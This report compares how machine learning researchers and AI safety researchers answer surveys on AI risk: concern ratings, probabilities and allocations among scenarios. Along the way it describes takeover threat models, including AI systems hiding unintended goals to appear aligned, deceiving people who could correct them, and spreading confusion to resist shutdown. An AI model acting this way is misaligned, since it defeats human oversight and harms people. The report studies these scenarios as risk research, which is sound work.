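# How machine learning researchers rate specific AI risk scenarios, and how safety researchers divide the risk

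## Three ways of asking experts about AI risk

Surveys of experts are one of the main sources of evidence on how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) could become. Researchers have run them since at least 2009, at first mainly to learn when machines might match human abilities, and later also to learn what could go wrong. Most answers concern events years away, so nobody can check them yet, but they show what people close to the technology expect. Newspapers often cite these surveys.

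Different ways of asking experts about AI risk can give results that look contradictory. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked 1,345 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. The top scenario was AI making false information easy to spread, which 86% said deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Many people who work on AI safety, by contrast, are most concerned about a takeover by AI systems with goals that nobody meant to give them. One of them is Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026)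 reported in *Driverless*.

Some of this gap may be real disagreement, but the two groups have also answered different questions. The published researchers rated how much concern each scenario deserves. Safety researchers have more often estimated how likely a catastrophe is, or which scenario would have caused it if one happened. One person could give both sets of answers without contradicting themselves.

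The 2023 ratings come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Of these surveys, only the 2023 one has concern ratings by scenario. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which writers often cite alongside it, gives probabilities of extinction and of loss of control but no such ratings. Another round took place in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method lists its results as still to come.

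### The two groups of experts

This report calls the researchers in the ESPAI "ML authors" because most of them work in machine learning, a branch of AI. AI Impacts selected them by publication record, regardless of their views on risk. For the 2023 survey, it collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one journal (JMLR). It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the reward for taking part was $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views about danger would not affect whether they replied. To keep the survey short, the organizers showed many questions to only a random part of the sample, so 1,345 of the 2,778 respondents rated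 the scenarios.

Machine learning experts may not be familiar with arguments about catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

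"Safety researchers" here means people surveyed or quoted because they work on AI safety or AI governance. Organizers usually find them through their employers or the meetings they attend, and the samples include dozens of people, not thousands. Many of them entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious, so a high estimate of risk from this group partly reflects who enters the field. They have also spent far more time on the arguments than most ML authors have.

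The groups overlap because some safety researchers publish at the same conferences and receive the same invitation. AI Impacts thinks they are probably more likely than others to accept it. It treats the 10.3% figure as a rough upper limit on their share of the sample, reasoning that anyone whose job is to reduce existential risk from AI would have chosen the top answer. The ESPAI results therefore mostly reflect the views of people outside the safety field. Expertise in either field does not imply a record of successful prediction. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents know AI research but have no special training in forecasting, and the same caution applies to safety researchers.

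### The scenarios and the terms

Five families of scenarios recur in these surveys:

- Misinformation is false or manipulative content that AI makes cheap to produce and spread, including deepfakes and campaigns to shift public opinion.
- Authoritarian control means rulers using AI to control their populations.
- Inequality means that the gains from AI go disproportionately to certain people.
- Engineered pathogens are viruses or other disease agents that dangerous groups make with the help of AI.
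- Loss of control means that humans become unable to direct or stop advanced AI systems.

The 2023 list shown to ML authors also included biased hiring systems, the automation of nearly all work, and people spending less time with one another.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's potential or power. Because the loss must be permanent, a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if civilization recovered. A world government that nobody could ever remove might count, even if it killed few people.

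Two further terms, misuse and misalignment, describe causes. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm, as with engineered pathogens, authoritarian control and much misinformation. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend, and safety researchers usually cite it to explain how humans might lose control. Misalignment can exist without loss of control, which is a situation people are in rather than a fault in a system. A weak system with unintended goals may do nothing worse than annoy its users, who can switch it off. Inequality fits neither term well, because it can grow while every AI system does what its owner wants and nobody intends any harm.

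Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a strong form of loss of control. As Wells quotes him, AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people, though not necessarily everyone, would die during or soon after such a transition. Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how long it lasts and what the AI systems do with their power.

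The families also overlap. In another of the Toronto lectures, covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano described how a system working against human control might recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the system could spread confusion about who was to blame. Misinformation would then be a step toward loss of control. Respondents who rate each scenario separately can ignore this overlap, but those who have to divide one total among the scenarios must decide where such a case belongs.

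### One respondent, three kinds of answer

Suppose that a researcher called Ines answers every kind of question. She and her numbers are invented.

A concern rating shows, on an ordered scale, how much concern an expert thinks a scenario deserves. In the 2023 ESPAI, the scale had four levels: no concern, a little, substantial and extreme. The question covered the next thirty years. Ines chooses "extreme" for misinformation because she already sees it and expects it to get much worse. She chooses "substantial" for the other four families.

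An absolute probability is the chance that something happens at all, ideally by a stated date. Ines answers 10% when asked for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

An allocation divides one total risk among scenarios, usually as shares that add to 100%. Ines must assume that AI has caused an existential catastrophe and then say how probable it is that each scenario was responsible. She gives 60% to loss of control, 20% to engineered pathogens and 1% to misinformation. Misinformation gets only 1% because, although she expects it to do a great deal of damage, she thinks societies can recover from it, and the question covers only catastrophes from which they don't recover.

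| Scenario family | Concern rating | Allocation | Absolute probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Extreme | 1% | 0.1% |
| Authoritarian control | Substantial | 15% | 1.5% |
| Inequality | Substantial | 1% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Substantial | 20% | 2% |
| Loss of control | Substantial | 60% | 6% |
| Anything else | No answer | 3% | 0.3% |
| All scenarios | No answer | 100% | 10% |

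She rated misinformation the most concerning scenario, as the ML authors did, but her allocation looks like that of a safety researcher who worries mostly about takeover. These answers don't contradict each other. Her case shows that a ranking by concern and an allocation can differ this much even when they reflect the same beliefs, though it proves nothing about what real ML authors believe.

### Converting one answer into another

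Ines gave only one absolute probability, the 10% at the foot of the last column. The figures above it follow by multiplication:

probability of a catastrophe through a scenario = total probability of catastrophe × that scenario's share

For loss of control this is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6%. If Ines had instead given a separate probability for a catastrophe through each scenario, adding them up would give her total, and dividing each by the total would give her allocation. This works only if the list covers every possibility and she counts each catastrophe only once.

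An allocation alone does not show how large the danger is. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% and assigns 80% of it to loss of control sees a 4% chance of catastrophe by that route. Someone who puts the total at 50% and assigns only 20% of it to loss of control sees a 10% chance, more than twice as high despite the much smaller share.

The total and the shares must also refer to the same event over the same period. Christiano puts the absolute probability of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He describes a "high risk" within three years but gives no figure for it. His 10% is not comparable to Ines's 10%, which covers every kind of AI catastrophe over most of a century. We cannot infer from it what share of the total risk he would assign to takeover, because that depends on how likely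 he thinks the other catastrophes are.

Multiplying one person's total risk by the share they assign to a scenario gives their probability for that scenario. The same calculation can mislead for a group, because surveys usually report medians (the middle answer when all are in order), and the product of two medians can differ from the median of the individual products. Suppose three people put the total risk at 2%, 10% and 50%, and the share from loss of control at 60%, 20% and 80%, respectively. Their own probabilities of a catastrophe through loss of control are 1.2%, 2% and 40%, so the median is 2%. Multiplying the median total (10%) by the median share (60%) gives 6%, three times as much. When the total and the shares come from surveys of different people, the product is at best a rough illustration.

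In the ESPAI, ML authors assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The ML authors then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. This is not an allocation in the sense used here, because it gives the probability of an extremely bad outcome if HLMI arrives, but not which scenario would cause it. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) lists the usual formats of ESPAI answers as a step on a scale, a probability or a future year. AI Impacts has reported no question in which ML authors divide a catastrophe among scenarios.

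Concern ratings are the obvious substitute, but they cannot be converted into probabilities or shares. The main reason, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge, is that a respondent may find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and their data cannot separate these. For example, two of Ines's colleagues might both choose "substantial" for engineered pathogens, one expecting a 30% chance of an attack that kills several hundred people and the other a 1% chance of an attack that kills nearly everyone. The first colleague's probability of an existential catastrophe would be close to zero, and the second's would be close to 1%.

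Knowing how likely and how severe Ines thinks each scenario is would not be enough to work out her ratings, because the four steps have an order but no fixed distance between them, and one person's "substantial" may be another's "extreme". She could also have rated all eleven scenarios "extreme", whereas in an allocation every point she gives to one scenario has to come from another. The 86% for misinformation is the proportion of people who chose one of the top two steps, not a probability.

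A questionnaire can avoid part of this problem by asking about likelihood and impact separately. The one in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) has one slider for how likely a scenario is in the next decade or two, from 0% to 100%, and another for how much impact it would have, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". A respondent can then rate extreme inequality as likely but moderate in its effects, and a terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon as unlikely but catastrophic. An allocation would still need the chance that each scenario ends in a loss from which humanity never recovers.

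## How safety researchers have divided the risk since 2021

Safety researchers have divided the risk among specific scenarios in at least one survey. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) ran it online in August 2020 and report the results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They invited 135 people, and 75 (56%) answered. Some were independent researchers, and the rest worked at organizations that study AI safety or governance, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the funder Open Philanthropy.

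Critics had challenged the original accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wanted to know which scenarios experts thought most likely, partly to help researchers choose which to study.

### The question and the scenarios

The survey asked respondents to divide the risk among five scenarios and a sixth option for anything else. It defined an existential catastrophe due to AI broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential.

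The five scenarios were:

- Superintelligence: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value.
- Influence-seeking systems: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once these systems are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
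- Pursuit of the wrong measures: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, not the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- War: developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which ends in an existential catastrophe. People cause it deliberately, for example with nuclear weapons, but it would not have happened without the developments in AI.
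- Misuse: one or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, other than in a war of that kind.

The label "superintelligence" comes from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Clarke and his colleagues later thought the label was probably a mistake, since the book describes many scenarios. Christiano wrote the original accounts of the influence-seeking and wrong-measures scenarios. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, explains how each scenario would work.

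Training favors AI systems that appear to do their task well. A system with a different, hidden goal also has reason to appear good at the task, because people will then keep it running and give it control of important resources. Many systems in use could therefore have unintended goals without anyone noticing. If something unusual then weakened human control, they might all start acting on those goals at once.

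AI systems that pursue the wrong measures would do damage more slowly. An AI system told to reduce the crime rate might make crimes harder to report, then deceive anyone who could correct the problem. If similar systems ran much of society, the official numbers would keep improving while people lost their ability to change what was happening.

These two scenarios and superintelligence all involve misalignment. Safety researchers often group the three as "AI takeover", although people lose only part of their influence in the wrong-measures scenario.

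### How the 75 respondents divided the risk

No scenario was clearly ahead, and the catch-all option had the highest mean and median. The published summary gives most of the figures as ranges. The individual means in this table come from a preprint of the full results.

| Scenario | Mean share | Median share |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 16% | 10% to 12.5% |
| Influence-seeking systems | 16% | 10% to 12.5% |
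| Pursuit of the wrong measures | 18% | 10% to 12.5% |
| War | 26% together with misuse | 10% to 12.5% |
| Misuse | 26% together with war | 10% to 12.5% |
| Other scenarios | 25% | 20% |

The two sets of means don't quite agree. In the summary, all five named scenarios had means between 15% and 18%, but the combined 26% for war and misuse averages only 13% each. Rounding cannot explain the whole gap, which may exist because some people's answers did not add up to exactly 100%. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall picture.

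The means are higher than the medians because a few respondents gave very large shares. For every scenario, at least one respondent chose 70% or more. The middle half of the answers spanned 15 percentage points for superintelligence (5% to 20%) and between 15 and 31 points for the other options.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between the individual answers and the mean. It was 13 points for superintelligence and between 9 and 18 points across all six options. For comparison, they imagined six equal camps, each completely certain of a different option. For each option, one camp would be 83 points from the mean of about 17% and the other five would be 17 points from it, an average distance of about 28 points. The deviations they measured were between a third and two thirds as large.

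The averages were similar even though many of the 75 respondents thought some scenarios less likely than others. 96% of them gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. But they had little confidence in these numbers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

Takeover looks more prominent when its three scenarios are combined. The median respondent gave them 50% in total, and the mean was 49%. (The three separate medians add up to at most 37.5%, another case where medians don't combine the way one person's answers do.) Respondents attributed about half of the risk to misaligned AI systems taking control, and the other half to war, misuse and everything else.

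Of the respondents, 69% said they now gave superintelligence, the oldest scenario, a lower probability than in their first year in the field. They may have come to find it less plausible, or they may have decided that some other catastrophe was more likely to happen first.

### Weaknesses of the one-half figure

The number of options may have influenced the result. Three of the six options were takeover scenarios, so someone with no opinion who divided 100% evenly would give takeover 50%. People who are unsure often lean toward an even division, and these respondents were very unsure. With one option for takeover and three for misuse, the same people might have given takeover less. The figure could instead be too low, because at least a few of the "other" scenarios that respondents described were variations on the three takeover scenarios.

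Respondents could also interpret the question in different ways. A reader of the results pointed out that the definition seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI system could have prevented it. Clarke and his colleagues had meant to include such cases, but one respondent remembered being unsure about them. Clarke and his colleagues also listed overlap between the scenarios as a limitation of the survey, and said they would do many things differently another time.

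With only 75 respondents, the order of the five named scenarios means very little. Their means differ by only about 3 percentage points. If the respondents were a random sample of a larger field, the mean for superintelligence would have a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of at least 1.5 points, or 13 divided by the square root of 75. The sample was not random, because 60 of the people invited did not answer, and their views could differ.

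Self-selection raises safety researchers' estimates of the total risk, but it doesn't necessarily change how they divide it, because every respondent has to assume that a catastrophe happened. The shares do depend on which kinds of safety researchers take part. Astral Codex Ten reports from the unpublished paper that people in government and policy work gave more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to alignment failures. The differences were around 10% versus 15%. Inviting more policy researchers would probably have reduced the share for takeover.

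The same respondents gave a median estimate of about 10% for the total risk of an AI-related catastrophe, or about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent one. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The estimate covered war, misuse and catastrophes that people survive, as well as human extinction caused by unaligned AI, so the blog post is too narrow in describing the 10% as the chance of that extinction alone. If takeover accounts for half of the total risk, the chance of a catastrophe through takeover would be about 5%, although multiplying two medians gives only a rough figure.

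### Bensinger's survey of risk from misalignment

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed a similar group in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). The recipients included people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, and some who had recently left OpenAI.

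For both questions, respondents estimated the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. One question was about this happening because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The other was about it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended (misalignment). The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

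To make the question about research more concrete, Bensinger suggested comparing the real future with one in which ten thousand well-coordinated researchers worked on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before human-level AI arrived. Several respondents thought that even this might not be enough, because developers could ignore the results or apply them badly. One gave 20% for insufficient research and 90% for misalignment, explaining that research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave 73% for insufficient research and 70% for misalignment, because research could also help with other AI risks.

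These respondents estimated the risk from misalignment, but not its share of all AI risk. A 30% risk from misalignment would be 75% of the total if the total risk from AI were 40%, but only half if the total were 60%. Bensinger did not ask for the total or for the risk from war or misuse. The answers to his two questions also can't be treated as separate shares of the total, because one catastrophe could result from both too little research and misalignment.

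Misalignment's share of the risk can't be calculated by using the total from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey. Dividing Bensinger's median of 30% for misalignment by their median of about 10% for all AI catastrophes gives an impossible 300%. The two surveys took place within a year of each other and drew on several of the same organizations. The wording may explain some of the difference, since one of Bensinger's respondents was unsure whether to count a future that was excellent but could have been far better. But Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also counted futures that fell drastically short, so much of the difference may come from who happened to answer.

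Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied. He had also argued publicly for taking the risk seriously, which could have influenced some answers. His colleagues at MIRI made up about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they were not much more likely than others to reply. However, 17 of the 44 respondents did not name an employer.

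He was also wrong about his own field. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his question about research. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents (58%) who did safety or strategy research at those organizations gave an answer above 10%.

### Individual estimates

Some safety researchers have published enough numbers for readers to calculate how they divide the risk. In 2023 Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He divided this total into three parts, which give the shares below.

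| Outcome | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 48% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity damages its future in some other way | 15% | 33% |
| Total | 46% | 100% (parts rounded) |

The 22% for takeover was 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for later systems that AI builds. His examples for the last group were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments during a period of very rapid change.

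His share for takeover, 48%, is almost the same as the 49% mean in the 2021 survey. The match is weak confirmation at best, because he is one person and his categories differ from the survey's. A permanent dystopia created by a dictator, for example, could count as misuse in the survey. He also would not have called all of the 46% risk "from AI", since some of it came from other technologies that AI would speed up. He called the numbers best guesses and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another.

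One person who replied to Christiano gave rough estimates of 24% for takeover and 31% for all the existentially bad outcomes they could categorize, so takeover made up 77% of that risk. They gave nearly the same probability of takeover as Christiano, but it was a much larger share of their total because they thought the world was robust and other catastrophes were less likely. These estimates are very uncertain, and the person also set aside 33% for futures that would not fit any of their categories.

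An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. Christiano's 2023 estimates included an 11% chance that most people would die because of a takeover within ten years of powerful AI, half the probability he gave to takeover itself. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction within 300 years. Someone who accepted his guess and put the chance of takeover at 20% would put the chance of extinction by that route at 5%. Takeover estimates therefore need to be multiplied by the chance that a takeover would cause extinction before they can be compared with ML authors' estimates of extinction.

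### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano's recent statements are about when a takeover might happen, and they don't divide the risk anew. Wells reported that Christiano, speaking in Toronto, called the chance of a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as rapidly as possible. He hoped the real risk was lower because governments might slow development. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that his figure of about 10% for the next year would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them much. In the same interview, he gave about a one-in-three chance that AI developers would build superintelligence within a year if they stayed on their current path.

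His 22% from 2023 took account of realistic efforts to prevent a takeover, so comparing it with the coin flip would misleadingly suggest that his estimate had more than doubled. When a reader asked in 2023 about a world with no such efforts, he put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at about 50%. That world is closer to what he was describing in Toronto, although developing AI as fast as possible is not the same as making no effort at all. His timing has changed more clearly. In 2023 he counted from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that might be, and he now describes a severe danger within a few years.

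He also told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. That remark doesn't show how he would now divide the risk of an existential catastrophe among takeover, war and misuse.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In May 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* listed only two surveys of safety and governance experts, one by Bensinger and one by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. Later surveys have asked about related subjects, but none appears to have asked safety researchers to divide the risk among scenarios again, as they did in 2021.

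Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Only 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, about ten people at most, and most of them had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship. Field warned that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

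He asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the claim that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, while academics averaged 2.9. Safety researchers averaged 1.6 and academics 3.3 on the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The groups were much closer on whether advanced systems will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, with safety researchers averaging 3.7 and academics 3.4.

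These results help explain why safety researchers worry more about losing control, but Field did not ask anyone to estimate the probability of particular scenarios. Experts can also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Asked an open question about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the belief that it comes from rogue AI. This expert was more concerned about slow harms that accumulate, such as fake news undermining a shared view of the world and automation increasing inequality.

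A larger group of people in the safety field answered a survey in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people working on existential risk. The organizers published answers from the 59 attendees who agreed to share them. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The question did not mention AI as the cause, so these estimates may include other dangers.

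The organizers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each problem. For takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, 43 of the 59 wanted more. For takeover by misaligned AI, the average answer leaned slightly toward fewer. Those who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned toward more resources for misaligned AI, and those who expected this later leaned toward fewer.

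These preferences don't measure how respondents divide the risk. A respondent might think that misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk but already receives most of the money, so the next dollar could do more good elsewhere. One attendee said that all the problems deserved more support and that their own answers mainly reflected which ones were most neglected.

The choice of attendees may also have affected the answers. One critic said the organizers had mostly invited people from one school of thought and had recommended essays that argued for more work on human takeover. The organizers agreed that the group was selective but said many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

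The 2026 answers suggest that safety researchers now pay more attention to people seizing power with AI, but we can't tell from those answers whether the share of risk from misaligned AI has fallen since 2021. Any comparison between ML authors' concern ratings and how safety researchers as a group divide the risk must therefore use the answers 75 people gave in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

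## The 2022 and 2023 surveys and their answers on extinction

Far more ML authors than safety researchers have answered questions about AI risk. The ESPAI had 738 participants in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Many gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Some gave a probability that this will happen because people cannot control AI, which is the closest the ESPAI comes to measuring how much of the danger is due to loss of control.

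### How AI Impacts ran the two surveys

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts listed everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Another team planned to survey the same population, so the organizers randomly divided the names between the two projects. AI Impacts then contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses between June 12 and August 3, a response rate of 17%. Only 536 of them (73%) were from people who finished the survey.

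In 2023 AI Impacts expanded its survey to three more conferences and a journal. It reached about 18,500 researchers, of whom 15% responded, and 95% of those who responded finished. Before writing to everyone, it offered $50 to 1,003 people chosen at random and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then made the offer to everyone. It also sent at least four reminders. The invitation did not mention risk, but it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organizers.

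Adding venues could have changed the results even if nobody had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking separately at the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. This group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

AI Impacts showed each respondent a random selection of questions, so a question usually has few answers because few people saw it. In 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

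The AI Impacts questionnaire for 2022 has seven parts:

1. When HLMI will arrive
2. Whether technological progress would then speed up sharply
3. How good or bad HLMI would be for humanity
4. What has driven AI progress so far
5. When AI will be able to do particular tasks
6. AI safety, including extinction
7. The respondent's background

None of these parts includes a question about how much concern a scenario deserves, so anyone who attributes a ranking of scenarios to the 2022 survey has probably confused it with the 2023 survey.

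### The extinction questions

Every extinction question began "What probability do you put on" and asked about something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The rest of the wording varied:

- The general question named "future AI advances" as the cause and set no deadline.
- The control question named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" and set no deadline.
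- The 100-year question, new in 2023, was the general question with "within the next 100 years" added at the end.

No respondent saw more than one of these. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the results for both years.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
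| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers barely changed between the two surveys, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. The middle half of the 2023 answers spanned 19 percentage points for the general question and 29 for the control question, so a median of 5% does not mean that most researchers think the risk is about 5%.

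Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference. The median was the same as for the general question, and the mean was less than 2 points lower. Respondents may expect most of the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

The "extinction" questions also cover futures in which people survive but are disempowered. AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. It acknowledges in its FAQ that it cannot tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some respondents commented on other outcomes. Shortening the result to "a 5% chance of extinction" can therefore mislead.

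Because of the broader wording, a permanent AI takeover that left most people alive would count in all three questions. A reader can therefore compare the answers with a safety researcher's probability of takeover without first multiplying that probability by the chance that a takeover kills everyone.

### Why the control question drew higher answers

Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by advances in AI, so the event in the control question can't be more probable than the event in the general question. Yet the median answer to the control question was twice as high in both years.

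Different people answered the two questions, so no individual respondent was inconsistent. AI Impacts suggested two explanations after the 2022 survey. One was that the group randomly assigned the control question happened to contain more worried people. The other was the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Someone might think a deadly flood in California after an earthquake is more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America, because the earthquake helps them imagine how the flood would happen. Similarly, it may be easier to imagine how extinction would happen when a question mentions "human inability to control" AI than when it mentions only "AI advances."

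The published figures allow a rough test of the first explanation. The typical error due to chance in the difference between two means is

√(SD₁² / n₁ + SD₂² / n₂)

where SD is the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers are) and n is the number of answers. For 2022 this gives about 2.7 percentage points, and the means were 4.8 points apart. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise about 8% of the time, so chance was a reasonable explanation. The 2023 samples were much larger. With standard deviations of 23 and 26 points, the typical error was about 1.2 points and the gap was 3.2. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The wording therefore probably did raise people's answers, though only by a few points on average.

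The medians make this effect look larger than it was. In 2023, 47% of people who received the general question answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who received the control question. Most people give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so this difference of 4 percentage points was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%, because it took the share answering at least 10% past one half.

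Alternatively, some respondents may have misread the control question and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control, which would give a higher number.

These answers cannot show what share of the total risk ML authors attribute to loss of control, even whether it is half or nearly all. Dividing the median for the control question by the median for the general question gives 200%, and dividing the 2023 means gives 120%, but a share cannot exceed 100%. The answers do suggest that ML authors take loss of control seriously when a question describes it directly.

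### Who answered

In October 2025, AI Impacts, which organized the surveys, published an FAQ defending them against common criticisms. Some of its answers are stronger than others.

One objection is that few people responded. AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but a rate of around 10% is typical when organizers invite more than 20,000 people. A similarly large survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. The ESPAI's response rate was therefore at least as high as those of similar surveys, but the people who replied may still think differently from those who didn't.

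A relatively small difference between these groups would matter. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. Suppose that only 48% of the people who did not respond would have said the same. Combining the two groups in proportion to their size gives

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48% = 49.5%

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted would then have put the chance below 5%. Differences of this size exist among the respondents. AI Impacts found a share of 48% among people who had worked in their current field for at least 20 years.

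AI Impacts has several reasons to think that its respondents are not unusually worried. The most persuasive is that respondents who said they had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the full group, 5%, for extinction or similar disempowerment. These people are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, according to Grace and colleagues.

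This rules out the theory that a small group of safety enthusiasts produced the 5% median, but not a milder bias in which people who find speculation about the future pointless ignore an email about "the future of AI progress". Some people also refused deliberately. According to the FAQ, AI Impacts asked people who had declined for their reasons in 2024, and 12 replied. Two of them cited consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. Twelve answers are too few to show how common such objections are.

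The organizers also used public information to compare a random sample of 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Correcting for these gaps would probably not lower the extinction figures. Industry and academic researchers had the same median, 5%, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates had a higher median, 10%. However, public profiles do not show what someone thinks about AI risk, so this check could miss the most important bias, a difference in views on AI risk between respondents and non-respondents.

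Another objection is that people may have quit when they saw questions about extinction, but this had little effect in 2023. The three extinction questions received 2,637 answers in total, equal to 95% of the number of respondents. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction.

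Dropout is a bigger concern for the 2022 survey, because 27% of respondents did not finish and the extinction questions came in the sixth of seven parts. Only 311 people answered an extinction question. The larger 2023 survey produced almost the same medians and means, so dropout probably did not distort the 2022 results much.

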